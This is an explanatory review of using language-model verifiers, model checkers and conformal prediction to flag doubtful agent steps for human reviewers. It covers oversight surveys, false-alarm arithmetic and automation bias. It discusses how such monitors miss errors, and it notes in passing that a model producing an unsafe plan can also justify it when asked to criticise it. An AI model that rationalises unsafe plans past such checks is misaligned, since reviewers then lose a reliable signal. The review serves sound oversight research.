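# Using language models to check AI agents' plans and runs and point people to the doubtful steps

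## What is being checked and why people cannot read all of it

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that works on a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or using a web browser. People use agents for programming, research and office work. An agent can do more in a few minutes than its user has time to read, and some of what it does is wrong. One solution is to have a language model check each step and direct the user only to the steps that look doubtful.

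Suppose the manager of a small charity asks an agent to thank everyone who gave more than $100 last year, and to enter the totals in a spreadsheet for the board. The agent proposes ten steps:

1. Open the file of donations.
2. Remove duplicate rows.
3. Keep the gifts from last year.
4. Convert foreign currencies to dollars.
5. Add up each donor's gifts.
6. Select the donors whose total is above $100.
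7. Look up their email addresses.
8. Draft a thank-you message.
9. Send it.
10. Write the totals into the board's spreadsheet.

A list like this, which an agent draws up before it acts, is a *plan*. As it works, the agent also leaves a *trace*, a record of its actions, their results and its own commentary.

At step 2 of this trace, the agent wrongly treated any two rows with the same name and amount as duplicates. A donor who gave $10 every month now appears to have given $10 in the year instead of $120, and gets no message. At step 3, the agent took "last year" to mean January to December without mentioning the choice, although the charity's financial year ends in June.

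Step 2 is *wrong*, and a program could establish that by itself from the file, where the twelve rows have twelve different dates. Step 3 is *ambiguous* because both readings of the year are reasonable and the file doesn't show which one the manager meant. Only she knows, so the best a program can do is detect that the agent made a choice and ask her.

A *verifier* is a model or program that judges whether a step, plan or result is right. A *flag* is the verifier's mark that a step needs a person's attention. Here, a good verifier would flag steps 2 and 3 so that the manager doesn't have to check the other eight. *Routing* means deciding which items a person judges and which the machine judges alone.

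The check can happen before, during or after the run. Before the run, the manager can clarify "last year" in ten seconds, but "Remove duplicate rows" looks harmless in the plan because the agent makes the mistake when it carries out the step. A verifier that works during the run can catch the deleted rows before step 9, but the work has to wait until someone answers. After the run, all the evidence is available, but the emails have already been sent.

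### How developers oversee agents now

Ten steps is a realistic size for a small job. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On average, each user instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, though some led to more than a hundred actions. *CodeTracer* (2026) found that different agents averaged about 20 to 41 steps per run on programming benchmarks. The raw logs are much longer than these step counts suggest. Across the 3,973 traces in *Graphectory Viewer* (2026), the average log had 35,664 lines and about three million characters, roughly the length of five novels.

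Most of this material is of no use to a person checking the answer. *HANSEL* (2026) reviewed 96 runs of web-browsing agents by hand and found that only about 3 of the 12 steps in an average run held evidence that a reader would need. The rest were steps such as loading pages, scrolling and searches that led nowhere. A reader could skip these steps, about three quarters of the trace, if they knew which ones they were. Without that knowledge, people do badly. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), participants missed errors in long traces and felt overwhelmed.

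Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents, and found four kinds of oversight. Developers set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent may never delete. They draft the plan with the agent and break the task into small pieces. They watch the agent as it works, though rarely, and most never deliberately read its reasoning. They also review the result afterwards, which they talked about more than the other three.

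Even there, few described a full review. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts:

- Developers treat the plan as a faithful account of what the agent did. "I don't care what it does in between," one of them said.
- They take passing tests as proof that the code is correct.
- They skim outputs and summaries for anything that looks odd.
- They trust the agent when the subject is unfamiliar.

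Checking only the plan would not help the charity's manager, because the mistakes were made in carrying it out. People's trust in work on unfamiliar subjects is harder to fix, because reading more of the work does not help. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and they "looked legit".

One exception was a developer working on serious production software, who reported reading and approving every line. The sample is also skewed, because twelve of the seventeen developers worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers, and on production software the developers mostly delegated tasks that took an agent a minute or less. Such short runs leave little to watch, which may be why so few developers monitored them.

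*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent survey, differs in part from the interviews. It questioned 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 57% reported that they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. This is self-reported, and "watching" can mean a glance. As in the interviews, volume was a problem, with 69% saying that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code agents write. Only 20% log or audit what their agents do. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking closely. Approval prompts are a weak safeguard anyway, because people catch only a small share of dangerous commands.

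These developers want something close to what a verifier that flags doubtful steps is meant to provide. In the same survey, 57% wanted the agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, of whom 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review and 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones to constant interruption. Some developers already improvise checks of this kind. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) observed 19 developers and studied 102 Reddit threads, where one person described having one company's agent write the plan and another company's agent criticise it until the two agreed. One of the observed developers explained why checking the plan is not enough: no plan captures everything the person intends, the agent fills the gaps by guessing, and the guesses become visible only at review.

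### Confirming a flaw and finding one

The approach rests on the premise that confirming a flaw someone points out is easier than finding it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) called this a key assumption in an OpenAI study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, and gave the example of a bug in code. One of their artificial tasks shows why it is plausible. A model has to set variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds. To find a fault in its answer, a person may have to check all the clauses. If a critic names one that fails, the person need only check that clause.

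In other work the advantage is less certain. At step 2 of the charity's task, the manager can confirm a flag that reads "these rows have different dates" in seconds. To confirm one that reads "the currency conversion may be off", the manager has to look up exchange rates for dozens of gifts, which is most of the work of doing the step again. The premise is an empirical claim that can hold for some kinds of error and not others.

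Saunders and colleagues also ran an early test of this premise. They asked paid labelers to find as many faults as they could in short summaries of a text. Some summaries contained a *seeded error*, a mistake inserted on purpose to test whether a reviewer finds it. Another labeler had written these summaries so that the error would be hard to spot. Labelers working alone found the seeded error 27% of the time. Labelers who also saw criticisms from a language model found it 45% of the time and took about as long. The summary's writer judged 71% of the assisted labelers' criticisms valid, against 73% for those working alone, so the assisted labelers were not just accepting whatever the model offered. These results support the premise for a task where the source text is a few pages long and the reader can check a criticism against it directly.

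The results were much less encouraging for program code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs with seeded problems. Some worked alone, some started from a review by GPT-4, and others started from a review that listed every seeded problem and was falsely presented as machine-made. Reviewers who started from GPT-4's review kept 89% of the issues it raised. They found more of the minor problems than people working alone, but no more of the severe ones. Starting from a review didn't save time, even when it listed every seeded problem, because reviewers still had to work out what each comment meant and check it in the code.

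GPT-4 is a weak critic by today's standards, so the failure to find more severe problems may not hold for newer models. The finding about time is harder to dismiss, since no future verifier can beat a list of all the seeded problems. However, the longest program had 528 lines, so reading all of it was practical, which is not true of a 35,000-line log.

### How many flags are real

Even if the premise holds, the value of flags depends on arithmetic that people tend to get wrong. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

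A verifier checks 1,000 steps, of which 20 are wrong. The *base rate*, the share of steps that are wrong before any checking, is therefore 2%. The verifier's *recall*, the share of real errors that it flags, is 90%, so it flags 18 of the 20 errors. The other 2 are *misses*, a term that also covers real errors that a reviewer does not catch. The verifier also flags 5% of the 980 right steps, and these 49 flags are *false alarms*.

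| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Right steps | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flags that mark real errors. Here it is 18 out of 67, or about 27%. This verifier judges 95% of all steps correctly, and still nearly three of every four flags point at nothing. The cause is the base rate: right steps outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so a small fraction of the right steps is more than nearly all of the wrong ones. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and a false-alarm rate *f* among right steps,

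precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The same verifier would have a precision of 67% if 10% of the steps were wrong, but only about 3.5% if 0.2% were wrong. As agents make fewer mistakes, a verifier's flags therefore become less likely to be correct, unless its false-alarm rate also falls.

Flagging steps can still help when precision is low. Suppose one reviewer reads only the 67 flagged steps and confirms 80% of the true flags, while another reads all 1,000 steps and catches half of the 20 errors. The first reviewer finds about 14 errors and the second finds 10, even though the first reads about a fifteenth as many steps.

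The comparison comes down to three numbers. Flags win when recall times the share of true flags that the reviewer confirms is greater than the share of errors a full reader would catch. In the example that is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 against 0.5. Full reading would win if any of the following were true, with the other numbers unchanged:

- The full reader catches more than 72% of the errors.
- The reviewer confirms fewer than about 56% of the true flags.
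- The verifier's recall is below 62.5%.

All of these are plausible. Radiologists are a fair comparison for people who carefully read every step. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) cites an estimate that initial screening misses 20 to 40% of breast cancers, so the readers catch 60 to 80%, a range that includes the break-even point. The same paper reviews many experiments in which people miss rare targets disproportionately often. Someone reading 1,000 steps to find 20 errors is also looking for rare targets, so catching half may be optimistic.

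This inequality does not include the effects of false alarms. A reviewer who has dismissed forty bad flags in a row may dismiss the next one unread, which lowers the share of true flags confirmed. A reviewer may also believe some false alarms. If the reviewer believed 20% of the 49 false alarms, they would "correct" about ten steps that were already right and undo much of the benefit of finding 14 real errors.

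If the verifier gives a confidence score, designers can trade one kind of mistake for the other by choosing the score at which it flags a step. A stricter setting might have 70% recall and flag only 1% of the correct steps. That gives about 24 flags with 59% precision, and the reviewer finds about 11 errors. Designers can rely on the scores for this choice only if the verifier has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

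### Over-reliance

In practice, flags change the reviewer's attention, which the example so far treats as fixed. *Over-reliance* means accepting a machine's judgment when it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms of it under the name automation bias. People act on incorrect advice, and they overlook problems that the system fails to flag.

The second form is more worrying for a scheme built on flags, because reviewers can easily take the absence of a flag as a sign that a step is fine, when the verifier may have missed the error. Suppose a weaker verifier, with 60% recall, is paired with a reviewer who intends to read everything anyway. The verifier flags 12 of the 20 errors, and the reviewer confirms between 9 and 10 of them. If the reviewer reads the unflagged steps as carefully as before, they catch half of the other 8 errors, for a total of about 14. If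 they stop checking the unflagged steps, the total stays just under 10, slightly worse than with no verifier.

Tufano and colleagues found a similar pattern in the code review experiment. Developers who worked alone commented on widely varying parts of a program, while those who started with a machine-generated review mostly kept to the places it pointed to.

The most direct evidence comes from mammography, where software has marked suspicious areas on images for many years. Patterson and Kunar summarise the earlier experiments, which found that correct marks reduce misses, but that when the software fails to mark a cancer, people miss it more often than they would without the software. One explanation was that a bright mark on an image draws people's attention. To test this, they replaced the marks with a written message beside the image and had students and other non-experts judge 300 mammograms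 each, a tenth of them with a cancer. Participants still over-relied on the software, so the pull of a visual mark cannot be the whole explanation. They missed fewer cancers when the message was definite and appeared only as a warning than when every image carried a verdict. This is a reason to be wary of agent verifiers that put green ticks on the steps that pass.

Warning people that the machine is fallible helps only somewhat. In Kunar and Watson's *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023), a mild warning had little effect. Explicitly telling people not to use the software's marks reduced both misses and false alarms in cases where the marks were wrong, though some over-reliance remained. When the experimenters repeated this stronger warning with rarer cancers, false alarms fell again, but misses did not.

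## VeriPlan: checking a plan against the user's own rules

Mistakes are easiest to fix before the agent acts on its plan. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio et al., 2025) presents a system for people who use a language model to plan everyday things, such as a week's appointments or a dinner for guests. The system turns the user's wishes into formal rules, then checks the plan with a *model checker*, a program that goes through every state a process can reach and tests whether each rule holds. The model checker is conventional software, not a language model, so how plausible the plan sounds does not affect the result.

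### From a wish to a rule

One of the paper's scenarios is a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 pm, with meatballs and cheesecake. The host types her request in ordinary English, and GPT-4 drafts a plan. In a separate step, GPT-4 picks out the conditions that a correct plan must meet and sorts them into categories, such as fixed times, order, and events that exclude each other. It then writes each condition in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what happens when. Three operators do most of the work:

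- G *p* means that *p* holds at every moment from now on.
- F *p* means that *p* holds now or at some later moment.
- *p* U *q* means that *p* holds until *q* happens, and that *q* does happen.

The rule "don't cook the meatballs before mixing the ingredients" becomes the formula (not cook) U mix, where U means "until". GPT-4 rewrites the formulas in the language of PRISM, an existing model checker, and also translates them back into English. The host ticks the English sentences that are correct, and VeriPlan checks the plan against only those rules.

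VeriPlan also converts the plan into PRISM's language, and the model checker goes through it state by state. Suppose the first draft has the host frying the meatballs at three o'clock and mixing the ingredients at four. This plan breaks the meatball rule, so the host and GPT-4 receive a list of the broken rules. GPT-4 then writes a new plan for the checker to test, with up to three attempts in all. The host sees the rules, plans and conflicts as linked blocks on her screen, and she can type questions about why a plan failed.

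Now suppose the second draft gets the cooking right but puts the party on Thursday. This plan should fail, but it could pass. The paper's table of templates, which GPT-4 uses as a guide, translates the wish for a party on Wednesday at 6 pm roughly as

G((Wednesday and 6 pm) → F party),

where the arrow means "if … then". In words, whenever it is Wednesday at 6 pm, a party takes place then or at some later time. A party on Thursday satisfies that. The correct rule is the same formula without the F.

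Other formulas in the table have similar faults if one reads them literally:

| Wish | Rule in the template | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Party on Wednesday at 6 pm | At 6 pm on Wednesday, F party | A party on Thursday passes |
| Pick up the children at 4 pm every weekday | At 4 pm on any weekday, F pickup | A single pickup on Friday passes for the whole week |
| Mix the ingredients before cooking | G((not cook) U mix) | Mixing first and cooking afterwards fails |

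The rules about the party and the children are too weak, so they miss violations. The meatball rule is too strict and causes a false alarm, because the extra G applies the rule again at every moment, including when the meatballs are in the pan and the mixing is over. The later conversion for PRISM may fix such faults or add new ones, and Lee and colleagues do not report how often translations went wrong.

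The host can check the rule only through its English version, which GPT-4 also writes. If it reads "The party is on Wednesday at 6 pm", she will tick it, because that is what she asked for. She can spot the fault only if the English stays close to the formula, for example "After 6 pm on Wednesday there will be a party at some point". Showing her a plan that the rule allows, such as the one with the party on Thursday, would probably help.

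### What the user can change

The user can correct a rule's wording and also set its strictness with a slider. At 100%, VeriPlan rejects any plan that breaks the rule. Below that, the rule is "soft", so a plan that breaks it can still pass, and the user gets a notice. For each check, VeriPlan draws a sample of the rules and is less likely to include rules with lower settings, so a soft rule can go unchecked in a given round.

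Participants in the user study liked the sliders for personal schedules, where priorities shift, but four of the twelve could not tell what a given percentage did. Six used the sliders for another purpose, raising the setting on rules that GPT-4 kept breaking to try to make it follow them.

Another scenario in the paper shows how loosening a rule can go wrong. A counsellor has to take three relatives from a waiting room to a counselling room. Hospital safety rules allow only one at a time, and one of the relatives cannot be alone with either of the others. After a few failed plans, the user sets the one-at-a-time rule to 50%, reasoning that two people might go together.

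A plan that meets every rule does exist. The counsellor takes the difficult relative across first, comes back for a second, and returns to the waiting room with the difficult one. She then takes the third relative across and goes back for the difficult one. One participant said they had not thought of bringing someone back until they saw it in a plan from the system.

The model checker tests one plan at a time, so three failures in a row don't show that the rules conflict. GPT-4 may not have found a plan that satisfies them. A user who doesn't know this may drop a safety rule unnecessarily.

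### The user study

Lee and colleagues recruited 12 people aged 19 to 48 through university mailing lists. Each person worked on two of three scenarios: the dinner, a busy week and the counselling session. In each scenario, they used four versions of the system in random order: the full system, one without sliders, one without the rule translator for reviewing and correcting the rules, and GPT-4 with no checking. Participants rated each version on seven-point scales after using it.

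They rated the full system as significantly more useful than each of the other three. They also rated it higher on satisfaction and output quality than both the version without rule review and GPT-4 alone. Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly.

These are all opinions. The study did not measure whether the plans were correct or whether participants noticed when they were wrong, so it can't show that people caught more errors or trusted the checker too much. Over-reliance is a real possibility, since participants described the model checker as a "safety net". That description is fair when the rules are right, but a host who has ticked the faulty party rule is less protected than she thinks.

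The behaviour of participants who could not review the rules is more informative than the ratings. Five of the twelve stopped after at most two attempts because the system had misread their wishes and they could not correct it. One explained that with wrong rules they would have to double-check every plan anyway, so making their own was more efficient. Stopping was sensible, but it depended on noticing that the rules were wrong.

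### What a pass guarantees

If *M* is the formal version of the plan and *φ* the formal version of a rule, a pass establishes that *M* satisfies *φ*. This is as certain as a mathematical proof, provided the checker has no bugs. However, the user cares about her own plan and her own wishes. A pass does not show that:

- *φ* expresses what she meant.
- *M* matches the plan that she reads on the screen.
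- She remembered to state every rule that matters.
- The agent will carry out the plan correctly.

In the charity's task, a model checker could confirm that the agent removes duplicates before adding up the gifts, but not that it identifies the duplicates correctly.

One study suggests that the accuracy of such checks depends heavily on which model does the translation. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had language models translate plans and goals for a model checker, and compared its verdicts with the known answers. The plans came from PlanBench, a benchmark of planning puzzles. With GPT-4o as translator, 35% of cases produced no verdict, and only 52% of the remaining verdicts were right, which is close to guessing. With GPT-5, 7% produced no verdict and 96% of the rest were right.

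In this test with GPT-5, a pass was more reliable than a failure. Fewer than 1% of the plans that passed were invalid, while the reported figures imply that about one in twelve of the plans that failed was valid. However, some of GPT-5's formal models passed without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do.

All of this work deals with small problems. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey published in August, found no study that used model checking on realistic long tasks, such as programming jobs with hundreds of actions. The number of states to examine grows too quickly as plans get longer and involve more facts. Work on the approach continues with *Soteria* (2026), which combines formally verified planning with enforcement while the agent runs.

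### Whether a language model can do the checking itself

Ramani and colleagues also asked the models to judge the plans without a formal translation. GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time, slightly more often than with the model checker. GPT-4o was right 80% of the time.

GPT-5's result is a reversal, because one of the reasons for building systems like VeriPlan was that language models were bad at this. The most careful demonstration comes from Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*. They gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 four kinds of puzzle, with 100 examples of each:

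- Game of 24: combine four numbers to make 24.
- Graph colouring: colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match.
- Blocksworld: plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld: the same planning problem with the names of the objects and actions disguised.

In one set-up, GPT-4 checked its own answer and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. In another, a *sound* checker, a conventional program whose verdicts are always right, reported the first error. In a third, GPT-4 received no feedback and answered the same question until the sound checker accepted an answer, up to 25 times. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

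| Puzzle | Single answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker names first error | Sound checker, 25 tries without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 14 |

When GPT-4 checked its own answers, its results got worse on every puzzle except Blocksworld, mainly because it rejected correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones. A sound checker improved results on all four puzzles. Except on Blocksworld, more tries helped GPT-4 at least as much as an explanation of its error, so most of the benefit came from having a reliable verdict.

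GPT-4 judged 500 Mystery Blocksworld plans with 79.6% accuracy, but only because 397 of them were wrong. Rejecting every plan would have scored 79.4%, and GPT-4 rejected 100 of the 103 valid plans.

Self-checking worked better with better instructions and newer models. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) gave the model a definition of each action, including what must be true beforehand and what changes afterwards. They told it to work through the plan action by action and keep track of the state. This raised the share of Blocksworld problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro solved from 49.8% to 89.3%. With a majority vote over five checks, the results came close to those with a perfect checker. The gains were smaller on a difficult delivery-planning task, where the share solved rose from 18.9% to 32.8%. A smaller model, Gemma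 2 27B, did not improve on Blocksworld.

The old finding therefore no longer holds for short puzzles with fully stated rules. Stronger models have appeared since GPT-5 came out in 2025, so self-checking on such puzzles should now be better still. However, GPT-5 was judging plans from a benchmark, whereas Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 judge its own. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* warns that a model that produces an unsafe plan can also justify it when asked to criticise it.

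Models' ability to check everyday plans is harder to judge, because nobody has written down what each action requires. Sound checkers are also of limited help with these plans, since they can test only the parts of a task that someone has formalised.

### Finding faults that no rule mentions

VeriPlan tests a plan only against rules that come from the user's request, so it can miss faults that the user would recognise but would not think to forbid. In a dinner plan, one such fault is putting the cheesecake in the oven before the oven is on. Several other designs look for faults of this kind.

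The simplest method is to have a language model read the steps in order. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) tested such a judge on TEACh, a collection of household tasks that people carried out in a simulator. The judge marks redundant or contradictory steps, notes where a step is missing, and gives a reason for each mark. In one recording, for example, someone switches the microwave off before it has been turned on, and in another, someone slices the bread but never assembles the sandwich. A second model edits the sequence, and the two models repeat the process for up to five rounds.

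The paper's summary reports up to 90% recall and 100% precision, but these figures come from different judges. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 90% recall with 80% precision. DeepSeek-R1 reached 100% precision but found only 62 to 68% of the errors. Gemini 2.5 had the best balance, with 89% recall and 99% precision. A simple rule-based program had 22% recall and 71% precision.

The results are good, but the judges were cleaning up human recordings for use as training data, and an agent's plans may contain other kinds of error. The judges also had trouble with steps whose purpose becomes clear only later. For example, when someone laying a table put a plate down and picked it up again, a judge wrongly marked the second pickup for removal.

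*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) adds temporal logic to this approach. It translates a robot's task into a formula, and a language model then examines each action alongside its neighbours and decides whether to keep, move or remove it, or to add a step before it. In a plan for making tea, it would detect that the robot pours twice and never adds any tea. The language model judges the plan and the formula only provides hints, so this is not a formal check like VeriPlan's.

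The formulas made little difference to ordering errors. With Claude as the language model, the system reduced these errors from 16.5 per plan to 9.5 with the formulas and 9.8 without them. One reason may be that the formulas can be very weak. The paper's example for making tea requires only that the robot heats water, adds tea and serves at some point, so a plan that serves first would satisfy it. Plans were missing about ten steps each with or without the system.

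Reading a plan step by step can also miss faults in how the steps fit together. *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plan that creates a poster and a chart, then passes each image to the tool meant for the other, though each step reads well by itself. The verifier treats the plan as a graph whose points are tool calls and whose links show which calls depend on which. A neural network designed for graphs scores the whole plan and estimates a risk for each step and link. A risky step may use the wrong tool, and a risky link may skip a step that should come in between.

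Hao and colleagues trained the network on correct plans to which they had added errors by swapping tools, deleting steps or merging several steps into one. If a plan's overall score is low, a language model can make up to three changes at the riskiest places, choosing from a short list of tools. The system keeps the new plan only if its score is higher. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4o's plans that exactly matched the reference plan, on four sets of 500 tasks.

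| Tasks | Original plan | GPT-4o revises it unaided | GNNVerifier guides the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools (HuggingFace) | 34.2 | 31.2 | 43.8 |
| Multimedia | 49.6 | 48.4 | 58.6 |
| Everyday services (DailyLife) | 72.8 | 48.2 | 78.8 |
| Large tool collection (UltraTool) | 36.8 | 30.8 | 42.8 |

GPT-4o's unaided revisions lowered the score on all four sets, most on everyday services. Some of the drop may be harmless, because the scoring counts a reasonable plan as wrong if it differs from the reference. The paper also reports better results than VeriPlan, but its version of VeriPlan only checks which tools can follow one another and has no user or personal rules. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the system Lee and colleagues built.

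### Which results a person should see

In all three of these designs, and in the self-checking experiments, the flags go to a language model, which edits the plan. Only VeriPlan also shows the results to the user. The papers on the other systems therefore contain no evidence on whether people would understand the flags, act on them or rely on them too much.

Automatic repair is often the right choice. If GPT-4 has the host frying meatballs before mixing them and corrects this on the next attempt, she doesn't need to know. Other results call for a decision that only she can make, or show that the check has not done its job:

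- **The rules themselves.** A person should read the English version of any rule with serious consequences before the first check, and look for wishes that have no rule at all.
- **No verdict.** When the translation fails, as it did for 7% of plans with GPT-5, the plan is unchecked and should not look like one that passed.
- **A strict rule that still fails after several attempts.** Either the rules conflict or the model has not found a valid plan. The user should know that both are possible before she loosens anything.
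- **A pass that depends on a soft rule.** The user should see which preferences the plan breaks, and which ones the checker skipped.

When a wish has several reasonable readings, such as the charity manager's "last year", the system needs to ask the user which one they meant, because a formal check would only test the reading the translator chose.

The step-by-step verifiers could send their flags to people too. GNNVerifier's risk scores suit this well, since a designer could let the model handle most of the risky steps and show the user those that involve spending money or sending messages. Showing flags to the user would also guard against harmful repairs. When the judge in the household study wrongly flags the second pickup of the plate, the editing model deletes a necessary step. A person laying the table would immediately see that the flag is wrong.

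## Robots that ask for help when an instruction is ambiguous

A formal check like VeriPlan's tests only one reading of an instruction, so a separate method is needed to detect when there are several. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented KnowNo, a well-known method for this from robotics. A robot using KnowNo acts alone when one next step stands out and asks a person when several are plausible.

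In one of their examples, someone tells a kitchen robot to microwave "the bowl" when two are within reach, one plastic and one metal. The metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire.

### From an instruction to a question

A language model plans the robot's actions from a text description of the scene. KnowNo then decides whether to ask:

1. The language model writes four different next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds E, "an option not listed here".
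2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the system reads off the probability of each letter.
3. The system keeps the options whose probability reaches a cut-off.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If more are left, a person chooses one, or stops the robot if none is right.

The multiple-choice format uses the probabilities of single letters, which avoids two problems with scoring whole sentences. A sentence's probability shrinks as the sentence gets longer, and two wordings of the same action split the probability between them.

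Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.55 to heating the plastic bowl, 0.30 to heating the metal bowl, and 0.10 and 0.05 to two other actions. With a cut-off of 0.2, both bowls remain options and the robot asks which one to use. With a cut-off of 0.4, it heats the plastic bowl without asking. The cut-off therefore determines how often the robot asks, and a designer can't just pick a number that looks sensible, because language models' probabilities are often poorly calibrated.

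### Setting the cut-off

KnowNo uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets the cut-off from earlier cases with known answers. The designers choose an error target *ε*, the share of cases in which they accept that the right option will be missing from the set. They collect *N* calibration cases and mark the right option in each. If the model gave that option probability *pᵢ*, the case's score is

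*sᵢ* = 1 − *pᵢ*.

A high score means that the model gave the right answer little probability. The designers sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position

*k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If this score is *q*, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

With 99 calibration cases and an error target of 10%, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so *q* is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2, as in the example with the bowls.

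This works if a new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, because its score is then equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right option.

This argument does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A poor model gives low probabilities to right answers during calibration, which lowers the cut-off, so more options stay in and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E, the system still met its target but needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2.

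Tasks with several steps need a stricter cut-off. If each of ten steps independently had a 90% chance of being right, only 35% of runs would be right throughout. To make its guarantee cover the whole run, KnowNo scores each calibration run by the step where the right option had the lowest probability. It then uses the resulting cut-off at every step.

### Where the guarantee stops

The 90% is an average over instructions. If 80% of instructions are clear and the robot always gets them right, it can get half of the ambiguous ones wrong and still reach 90%. The figure is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases, the true rate for a given set usually lies between about 84% and 95%. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter internal target so that the rate would reach the promised level with 99% probability.

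If the right option is missing and several wrong ones remain, the robot asks for help, and the person can stop it. If only one wrong option remains, the robot acts on it without asking, so nobody has a reason to check.

The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases, which is a bigger problem for office agents than for a robot that works in one kitchen. The charity's manager would need a few hundred past instructions of the kind she will give in future, each labelled with the right reading. The labelling is manageable, since Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half for 400 single-step examples and four hours for multi-step ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) is one attempt to adapt the method to changed conditions.

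The guarantee and the experiments both assume that the person always answers correctly, so the experiments don't show whether people choose well or come to rely too much on a robot that doesn't ask. If the robot asked for help in two thirds of tasks and people chose wrongly one time in twenty, about three more tasks in every hundred would fail.

### Results on robots

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85% correct plans, and on a robot arm that sorted toy food by a person's partly unstated preferences, with a target of 75%. They compared it with a simpler rule that adds options in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold. To make the comparison fair, they tuned this rule to produce as many correct plans as KnowNo.

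| Task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Runs with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |

KnowNo met both targets for correct plans, though the robots sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The simpler rule does just as well as KnowNo, so most of the improvement over a robot that never asks comes from asking at all. Conformal prediction reduces the number of questions and lets the designer choose the error rate in advance.

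The robot still asked for help in 92% of the sorting runs and at 58% of the steps. Ren and colleagues made the scenarios ambiguous on purpose, so a robot with ordinary instructions would ask less often. To reduce the number of questions further, *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planning model itself so that fewer options pass the cut-off. It reports fewer requests for help than earlier methods.

### Ambiguity that is not worth a question

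A low probability can mean that the instruction is ambiguous, but it can also mean that the model doesn't know something obvious. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) separates these cases using 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each with an ambiguous and a clear version. If someone asks for coffee in "a mug" and there is a ceramic mug and a glass one, the robot should ask which to use, because only the person knows which they prefer. It should not ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad. An unnecessary question does less harm when it concerns safety, such as which plate can go in the microwave.

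Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo and two related methods with four language models, the strongest of which was GPT-4. All the methods had difficulty, and they conclude that the models' probabilities are probably a poor measure of uncertainty. A system that relies on these probabilities can still meet the guarantee by asking a great many questions, but the questions may be the wrong ones.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

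Another way to detect ambiguity is to have a model do the task several times and compare the results. *ClarifyGPT* (2023) does this for programming. The model writes several programs for the same request, and the system runs them on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the model compares the programs and writes a question about the difference. In the charity's task, one program might count gifts from January to December and another from July to June. Their totals would differ, so the system would ask the manager which year she meant.

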